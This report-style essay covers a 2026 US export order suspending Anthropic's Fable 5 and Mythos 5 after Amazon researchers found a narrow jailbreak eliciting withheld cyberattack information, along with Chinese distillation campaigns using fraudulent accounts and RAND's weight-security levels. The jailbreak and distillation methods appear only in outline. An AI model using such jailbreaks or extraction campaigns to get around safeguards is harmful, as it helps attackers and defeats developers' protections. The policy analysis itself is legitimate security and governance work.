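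Anthropic had said at the launch that somebody would probably find a jailbreak eventually. It distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a class of behaviours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that testers, including the American and British governments, had spent thousands of hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who told Reuters that the US government had also approved the release.

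Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. In March the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was challenging that decision in court.

### From Amazon's warning to the order

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials about Fable 5. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that the model was supposed to withhold. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had a financial reason not to damage the company, although it also develops its own AI models. One unnamed source said the government had asked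 Amazon for its opinion of the model.

The White House held a series of meetings on Friday involving President Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026). Officials also called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, several times. Amodei argued that Amazon had found a narrow bypass. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told Amodei he was making a bad decision.

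The two sides disagree about how much opportunity Anthropic had to avoid the order. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. White House officials told Politico they had spent hours asking the company to work with them. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if officials discussed the jailbreak for hours without describing it as a national security threat. In its own statements, Anthropic does not mention the 90 minutes and says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and took effect immediately.

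Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order in a letter to Amodei. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

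### Eighteen days

Anthropic's technical staff met officials nearly every day. On Sunday 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, asking Lutnick to lift the order. Four days later two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent him twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked what tests the decision rested on, whether the Commerce Department had tested other companies' models in the same way, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

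On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the ban. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again the next day.

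By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic said researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

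- earlier access to new models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, for testing before release
- quick notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

The second letter mentions a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but, as Axios noted, does not elaborate. So it is hard to tell which of these promises the government demanded and which Anthropic volunteered.

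### The reasons given

| Who | Reason given for the order | What they said about Chinese access |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick's letter, 12 June | Risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models | China is among the countries of concern, but press and legal accounts of the letter mention no actual access |
| Anthropic, 12 and 13 June | Believed the jailbreak was the reason | Officials had not raised it in their talks |
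| Unnamed person cited by Albergotti, 13 June | Partly suspected Chinese access | A China-linked group was suspected of having used Mythos |
| David Sacks, 13 June | A jailbreak that Anthropic refused to fix | Did not mention China |
| Jeffrey Kessler, July | The government's own evaluation of the risks | Not mentioned in press coverage of his testimony |

Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department. A House committee asked him in July about Jassy's reported warning. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he answered, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, but he did not describe its assessment in this case.

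Reuters and Bloomberg both saw Lutnick's letter. Reuters reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, while Bloomberg reported that Lutnick had given no basis for the restrictions. The two accounts are compatible, because the law he cited requires such a risk, and he could assert it without giving evidence. A fear of what China might do with the models is also weaker than a claim that a Chinese group had already used one.

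The only known source for that stronger claim is the one person Albergotti cited. He wrote that it was unclear which organisation had accessed Mythos, how it had done so, and how the White House had found out. He did not mention the online group that had reportedly used Mythos Preview in the spring, or say which version of Mythos the China-linked group had used.

Later retellings added details that were not in Albergotti's article. Nolan attributed the claim to "unnamed sources", in the plural, and wrote that the Chinese group was suspected of using the same jailbreak that Amazon had found, a connection Albergotti had not made. The Washington Examiner specified Mythos 5, though it added "if confirmed". CyberMaterial, a security news site, changed the suspicion to "intelligence suggested". A reader of all these articles might think that several sources agreed, when each article was repeating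 the same anonymous remark. O'Brien (2026), writing for The Verge, was more careful and noted that the White House had not confirmed the report.

No official has publicly confirmed it since. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, estimated a roughly 20 percent chance that a China-linked organisation had gained meaningful access. It said that SK Telecom, a South Korean company, had access through Glasswing, but doubted that the company could be fairly called China-linked. The estimate is a judgement based on public information and adds no new evidence.

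The scope of the order gives the suspicion some indirect support. The jailbreak affected Fable 5, and the few organisations with Mythos 5 already had a version with fewer safeguards, so the jailbreak alone was a poor reason to withdraw Mythos 5. Suspected Chinese access to Mythos would have been a better reason. The order also restricted only foreigners, although American criminals could use the jailbreak too. But officials may have included Mythos 5 because it is the same underlying model as Fable 5, and they may have restricted only foreigners because export law gave them no power over anyone else.

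The settlement suggests that the jailbreak mattered more than the suspicion about a Chinese group. The government allowed worldwide access to Fable 5 again after Anthropic added a classifier against Amazon's technique, and neither side announced any new check on who was using Mythos. If officials seriously suspected a Chinese group, it is odd that they did not ask Anthropic to check its account records, unless they were protecting a source or thought one of the company's customers was involved.

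### How export law reached users inside the United States

American export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. If a company in California gives controlled technology or source code to a French engineer working there, the law treats this as an export to France, known as a "deemed export". The rule applies to anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and to organisations incorporated abroad.

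Such an order can also affect a developer's customers. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that an American firm might break the rules if its internal software automatically sent requests from foreign employees to a restricted model. Many firms would first have to find out which of their programs used the model.

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence. The department can send these letters without consulting the public, and had used them before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler testified that the department also did not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, and had not put this order through an interagency review.

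The letter cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first comes from a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. The second lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern some factual basis, but said nobody had used the rule to require a licence for every foreigner in every country before.

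The main legal doubt is whether using a model counts as exporting it, since the user receives only answers. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they receive no code or technology. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. This suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

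The government could answer that distillation makes access nearly as good as a transfer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubted that this would persuade a court. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but exempts object code, the version that a computer runs, even though engineers can reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work. By the same reasoning, the possibility of laboriously copying a model's abilities from its answers would not make every answer an export.

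A different argument concerns what the models' answers contain. Just Security pointed out that a foreign adversary does not need the weights if it can get a public model to write, for example, missile guidance code. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggested that some answers might be controlled technology, because the law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled goods. This argument would more easily justify blocking dangerous answers than banning all foreign use. Harvard Law Review added that Lutnick's letter named the models themselves without specifying which controlled goods their answers might help to build.

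The law fits model weights much better. The Biden administration had already issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, which put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list and limited how many advanced chips many countries could buy. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation".

If the rule had survived, it would have barred Anthropic from sending its weights abroad without permission. It would not have addressed either of the problems reported in June 2026, because neither involved the weights. Controls on weights also do not prevent theft, since a thief would not apply for a licence. Their main use is to stop a developer from selling or moving its weights to places where a rival could get them. Rozenshtein noted that a strict rule on weights could also shut out the foreign researchers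 a developer needs to make its models safer.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the court may have no reason to decide the question.

### Arguments for and against the order

Supporters argue that the government had to act before it could be sure. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), a lawyer's account of both sides, described a sweeping suspension as the conservative choice if officials believed that a jailbreak gave foreigners dangerous hacking abilities. Officials could stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. The order was reversible, unlike most of what a foreign intelligence service could do with a list of unpatched software flaws. If Sacks's account is right, the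 government had first asked for a milder measure.

The argument depends on how much the jailbreak unlocked. Sacks described it as giving users the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic called it a request to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company later repeated Amazon's tests with other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. One flaw came with a demonstration of how to exploit it, and every model Anthropic tested, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, could produce that too.

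Another of those models was Kimi K2.7, made by Moonshot, a Chinese company that faced a separate copying accusation that July. If Anthropic's results are right, cutting off Fable 5 only kept from China abilities that a Chinese model already had. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, but its results are easy to check, and Katie Moussouris, an independent security specialist who read Amazon's report, described similarly limited findings. She told the Washington Examiner that the prompts had produced material that could help find flaws, and test scripts that could be turned into a demonstration of an attack. However, Anthropic's tests are relevant only to the jailbreak accusation. A Chinese group with access to Mythos itself would have had abilities that no other model offered.

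The government could have run the same tests before it issued the order. A few days would probably have been enough, and Anthropic says it had set up monitoring to detect jailbreaks and shut them down in the meantime. Waiting would have been riskier if officials had good evidence that a Chinese group was using Mythos at the time. Even then, they could have asked Anthropic to close the suspected accounts.

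The order was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but it also hurt people who defend computer networks, as CEPA, a Washington research centre, argued. R Street, a free-market think tank, quoted a security researcher who called the order an "own goal" and asked whether the government could now switch off any AI company's models whenever someone found a flaw. All software has flaws, and Anthropic had said the same about jailbreaks, warning that a ban after every narrow jailbreak would halt new releases by every developer.

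Other critics objected to how the government had acted. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a supporter of government oversight complained that the administration had set up a voluntary review process only ten days earlier and then bypassed it with "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, thought the order might discourage companies from being open with the government about their models. That would be serious, because officials depend on the companies for much of what they know about copying and misuse.

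Some suspected a political motive. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged such doubts when he wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have broken with the company. Sacks denied any connection, and the quick settlement supports him somewhat, since an administration mainly seeking to punish Anthropic could have kept the models offline for much longer. The episode also prompted calls in Europe and Britain to depend less on American AI, and Lawfare, a legal and security website, predicted that foreign users' trust would be hard to regain.

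### Effects on later releases

OpenAI was the first company affected. On 26 June, at the administration's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had approved. OpenAI described this as a short-term step towards a wider release within weeks, and said such government reviews were not sustainable.

The administration's formal policy was still the executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary process. Developers may give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early use. But Kessler told the House committee that his bureau could restrict the models of companies that did not take part, according to S&P Global. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had made that threat believable, and a developer with a powerful new model would be taking a large commercial risk if it declined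 the review.

An administration official told Axios that other models then on the market did not reach the level of Mythos, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. The administration had not published a test for that level. Mayer Brown suggested that the Commerce Department could define the technical features that worried it and publish a control for all developers. Companies would then know in advance which models needed permission.

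Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began work on a common scale for jailbreaks, which would also help a government decide when to act. Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. The scale does not cover the other suspicion reported that June, that a foreign group was using the model. None of the commitments Anthropic published in the settlement set out how a government should check such a claim with the developer before acting.

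## Observed cases: responses to Chinese copying of American models, 2025 to 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's two best models within about a day of hearing about a jailbreak. It has moved much more slowly against the Chinese companies it accuses of distilling American models. Microsoft first suspected distillation in 2024. By early December 2026 the government had publicly accused six companies but announced no sanctions on any of them for distillation.

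### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download the weights. On mathematics and programming problems it scored about as well as o1, then OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". A week after the release, Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

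OpenAI soon claimed to have evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers. OpenAI and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The suspicion dates to 2024, according to Just Security, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service for programmers. David Sacks spoke of "substantial evidence", but neither he nor OpenAI published it.

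In the journal Nature that September, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples copied from OpenAI, although the web pages used to train the underlying model included some answers written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, which made it harder to copy, but a copier could still have used the final answers. Outsiders cannot inspect either company's records.

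Some of the American measures introduced around the time of R1's release were not responses to it. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before the release. In the same week the Commerce Department put Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.AI, on the Entity List for helping to modernise China's armed forces. In March 2025 the department added 80 more organisations, including six subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur, but not DeepSeek, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. The department's stated reasons were mostly military computing and gaps in earlier sanctions, so it would probably have added much the same organisations without R1.

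R1's release prompted bans on DeepSeek's app. Texas barred it from state devices within two weeks, and New York and Virginia followed in February 2025. Officials were mainly worried that Americans' data would end up in China, which would have justified the bans equally well if DeepSeek had not copied American models.

The effect on chip controls is harder to isolate. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. Biden's officials had already considered requiring one, but R1 gave supporters of the requirement a new argument, because DeepSeek had trained its models on a similar chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. The administration backed down that summer. It later agreed to sales of the more powerful H200, with 25 percent going to the US government, according to Roll Call's *Chip export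 bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to require licences for such exports, over Sacks's objections.

A year after DeepSeek released R1, American policy on chip sales to China was in one respect looser than before. Opponents of chip controls could cite R1 as proof that the controls had failed, while supporters could cite DeepSeek's founder, who had said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips, not money, was his company's problem.

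### The accusations of 2026

| Date and accuser | Accused | Evidence published | Action promised or proposed | Known result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Numbers of exchanges and accounts, and the skills each firm wanted | Better detection, and sharing findings with other companies | Leading American developers began sharing information |
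| 23 April, White House | Unnamed groups, mainly in China | A general description | Sharing intelligence, exploring penalties | Diplomatic warnings |
| 22–23 July, Kratsios and Bessent | Moonshot | None | Sanctions and blacklisting "on the table" | No sanctions announced |
| 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI | Six companies | Lists of the models and skills copied | Advice to American developers | Stronger safeguards at Anthropic |
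| 20 November, two House committees | Chinese developers in general | Findings drawn from company records, public research and classified briefings | Penalties, for Congress and the administration to consider | None yet |

Anthropic's February report gave outsiders the most information. It attributed about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges it described to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three. Google had cited an attack on its Gemini model that used 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fraudulent accounts in six weeks (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

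In April the White House backed the accusation but offered little new evidence. In his memorandum, Kratsios described tens of thousands of proxy accounts and promised to share intelligence with American companies, including details of the copiers' tactics, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lawfare's writers were "underwhelmed" by the promised measures. The day after the memorandum, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

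OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation by then, but uncertainty about antitrust law limited what they exchanged. One company's list of suspicious accounts can help another defend itself, but competitors risk a lawsuit if they coordinate too closely. Just Security recommended that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission state that such narrow cooperation is legal, as they had done for cybersecurity in 2014.

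On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to develop its new model, Kimi K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with advanced Nvidia chips, or used them in Thailand. He did not explain how the government reached these conclusions. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*.

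The dates limit what Moonshot could have gained from Fable 5. The model came out on 9 June and, because of that month's export order, had been available for less than four weeks in total when Kratsios made his accusation. K3 was already out by then. A few weeks is long enough to collect millions of answers, but K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot must have begun training a model of that size well before June. Fable 5's answers could therefore have improved K3 only in the last stages of training. China's Commerce Ministry also raised the issue of timing, complaining that American officials had ignored how close together the two countries' models came out, according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026).

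In September the accusation widened from one company to six. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Moonshot had taken "significant" data from Fable 5. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

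The agencies' DeepSeek list conflicts with public release dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of the twelve came out after the original R1. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions. But three of the twelve, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies gave. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a licence allowing almost any use. These mistakes suggest that nobody checked the public version very carefully, but they do not disprove the main charge, for which the agencies may have good classified evidence.

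The evidence that the Chinese government knew about the copying is also indirect. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. Reuters found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheap enough for factories, but does not tell companies to distil American models. One person said that developers had recently asked China's industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins. If so, the regulator now knows about the practice, but did not necessarily order it.

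The November report came from the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China. They had obtained records from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, to learn why American companies use Chinese models. The committees found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". They based this partly on the September advisory, so it does not independently confirm the advisory's claims. They also held classified briefings and added a classified annex, which may contain better evidence that the public cannot assess.

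### China's replies and the legal question

China has denied the accusations without publishing any evidence of its own. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators told US Commerce Department officials that distillation was a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the regulators were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific. Later that month, Bessent threatened sanctions, and China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism".

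The ministry replied more fully to the September advisory. It called distillation "a neutral technical means" that developers everywhere, including American ones, use, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. The ministry said American companies had also distilled Chinese models, and accused the security agencies of treating private companies' interests as national security. It offered talks but threatened unspecified "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

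The ministry is right that distillation is common. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. But the ministry's comparison with American companies that distil Chinese models is weaker, because many Chinese developers allow distillation. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly permits people to train other models on R1's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, and Anthropic does not offer its service in China. The American complaint is mostly about the lack of permission and the use of false accounts, which the ministry's general defence of distillation does not address.

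Breaking a company's terms of use is a breach of contract but not necessarily theft. Under American law, copyright protects only work with a human author, so an AI model's answer may belong to nobody. An answer that a developer gives to every paying customer is also hard to call a trade secret. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) thought existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets would probably not be enough to deal with state-linked copying on an industrial scale.

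American developers are also in an awkward position when they complain about copying, because they trained their own models largely on other people's work, much of it collected from the internet without permission or payment. Writers, artists and publishers are suing them for it. A court could still treat the two cases differently, since reading a public web page does not require a fraudulent account. But Congress may struggle to protect what models produce without also strengthening the claims of people whose work was used to train them.

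### Sanctions, laws and chips

The United States could have put the companies on the Entity List without a new law, and by July Bessent was publicly threatening to do so. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had still not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation by mid-October. Neither the press nor officials have reported such a listing since.

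Diplomacy may be one reason. The White House issued its April memorandum shortly before Trump travelled to Beijing, and he was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November. The Chinese threat of countermeasures would also have given officials reason to hesitate. No official has publicly given either explanation. It is equally possible that the evidence was too weak to defend, or that officials thought threatening sanctions was more useful than imposing them.

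Adding a company to the Entity List might not have achieved much by itself. Z.AI had been on the list since January 2025, but according to the House committees, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The list restricts exports to a company, but until November it did not prevent a Chinese developer from renting advanced chips abroad.

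Congress has proposed more than it has passed. The main bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 43–0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. It would have the government publish a list of copiers and decide whether to blacklist them. It would also allow, but not require, the president to freeze their property. Just Security supported this discretion because a president can offer to withhold sanctions from a company that stops copying.

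The Center for Data Innovation objected that the bill defines copying largely by violations of terms of service. Companies write those terms, so a company could turn an ordinary research method into grounds for sanctions by changing its contract. The Chinese ministry made a similar complaint, that American developers put unfair terms into their user agreements.

In August Senator Bill Hagerty introduced the BLADE Act against Chinese distillation, according to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026). A milder House bill in October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology agree on a definition of distillation attacks with industry and publish voluntary standards for preventing them (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*). None of these bills appears to have become law by early December, and any that Congress does not pass before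 its term ends in early January will lapse. The Republicans who chaired the November investigation will lose their chairmanships because Democrats won the House, but the 43–0 vote suggests that Democrats will keep pressing for action.

The strongest action restricted computing power. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain overseas data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Operators already supplying it must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

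Distillation was at most one of the reasons for this rule. The House had passed a bill on remote access to chips in January, before Anthropic's report. In the weeks before the rule, the press widely covered a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to get restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the scandal as a main cause of that month's push in Congress for tighter controls. The rule also applies to Chinese companies that nobody has accused of copying.

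Moonshot, one of the accused companies, usually releases a major model about every six months, but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, people familiar with the company told Reuters (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). Congress may restrict chip exports further. In late November, a Senate amendment to the annual defence bill would have banned exports of some of the most powerful chips to China, though the House version had nothing comparable (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

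### How much of China's progress distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer they gave. Helen Toner, who has less at stake, told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason.

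DeepSeek's technical report on R1 describes a test of distillation, although from DeepSeek's own model to an open one. DeepSeek trained a medium-sized Qwen model from Alibaba in two ways. The model solved 47 percent of the problems in an American mathematics competition when it learned to reason by trial and error, and 72.6 percent when it instead learned from about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. R1 itself solved 79.8 percent. Distillation was therefore much the better method for a smaller model, and cheaper, but the report concludes that going beyond the best existing models would still take stronger base models and more training by trial and error.

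A copier may not need many examples. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for another Qwen model. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude could therefore have been valuable, and MiniMax's 13 million were not necessarily 87 times as useful. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of the benefit, just as the number of stolen files was a poor measure of what East Germany gained. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

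Most of the Chinese papers that Reuters described concern smaller models and particular skills, such as answering questions in foreign languages or planning how to divide a programming job among several AI agents. They don't measure how much distillation contributed to a flagship model like K3. Measuring that would require training the same large model twice, once with answers from American models and once without. Only the developers could afford this, and none has published such a test.

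Pretraining gives a model its basic abilities and uses enormous computing power, while post-training improves how it does particular tasks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that safeguards against distillation mainly affect post-training, and therefore the smaller updates that developers release between flagship models. He expected limits on computing power to have a major effect on the large pretraining runs behind the flagships.

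The House committees treated the Z.AI model's skill at cyberattacks as a sign of the danger from Chinese models, but it is also some evidence that copying doesn't explain all of the model's success. Access to Mythos Preview was limited and Fable 5 screened out dangerous requests, so it would have been hard for Z.AI to collect examples of that skill directly. Z.AI could have improved its model's general programming by distilling other American models, as the agencies allege, and then developed the hacking ability from there.

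China's lag of six or seven months could result from either copying or independent research. A company that copies each new American model would always be a few months behind, but so would a company that does its own research with fewer chips.

Z.AI planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that this was partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. If so, Z.AI relied on answers from American models enough that losing them helped delay a major release. Yet in the same month it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let the model match others about three times as large.

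If Chinese developers keep pace while the safeguards hold, distillation cannot have been the main cause of their progress. If they fall further behind, the cause will be harder to identify, because the new limits on overseas computing power took effect just as the safeguards were starting to work. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that it would be clear in 2027 whether Chinese chips could sustain long training runs. Moonshot and Alibaba are more exposed to the limits because they depend more on overseas data centres, while Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its chips. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind much faster than the other two, the loss of computing power is the more likely explanation, since the safeguards apply to all four.

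## Security reviews and criminal cases: how exposed model weights are

A rival's chance of stealing a frontier model's weights depends largely on how well the developer protects them, which outsiders can judge only roughly.

### RAND's five security levels

Security specialists often describe how well model weights are protected using the SL1 to SL5 scale published by RAND (2024). Each level is a set of protections meant to stop one of five types of attacker. RAND's researchers listed 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, from simple trickery to a military takeover. They then estimated how likely each type of attacker was to succeed with each method, relying on judgement rather than counts of real attacks. They gave one method less than a 20 percent chance of working for an amateur and more than an 80 percent chance for the most capable states.

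| Level | Attacker the protection should stop | Size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
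| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND offered the levels as guidelines, not requirements. Its recommended first steps included keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and watching for disloyal employees. It thought developers could take all of these steps within a year, but few had. Some of the protections needed against the most capable states were not yet feasible. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* from May 2026 tries to set out the highest level in a way that still lets researchers work productively.

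The scale is already somewhat dated, because AI has made weaker attackers more capable. According to CyberScoop, a 2026 Anthropic threat report concluded that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. If that is even partly true, a developer at SL3 can no longer count on stopping every criminal gang.

The scale also covers only weights. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to training methods and other know-how, listing 44 ways to steal them and five levels of protection. Know-how is harder to guard because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads.

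### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If the rating is right, either company could probably stop most criminals but not a serious attempt by China. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' protections, as saying the companies were "not even fully" at SL3.

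Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems. The company added that it publishes little about its defences to avoid helping attackers, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. OpenAI and RAND did not immediately comment.

RAND assessed Anthropic from outside, so it may not know about protections that Anthropic keeps secret or weaknesses that only an inspection would find. But Anthropic had already acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. It said it did not believe any leading developer had reached that standard. Companies seldom exaggerate their own weaknesses, so this is better evidence than an anonymous rating. The admission about insiders also fits a rating slightly below SL3,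 since SL3 is supposed to stop insiders.

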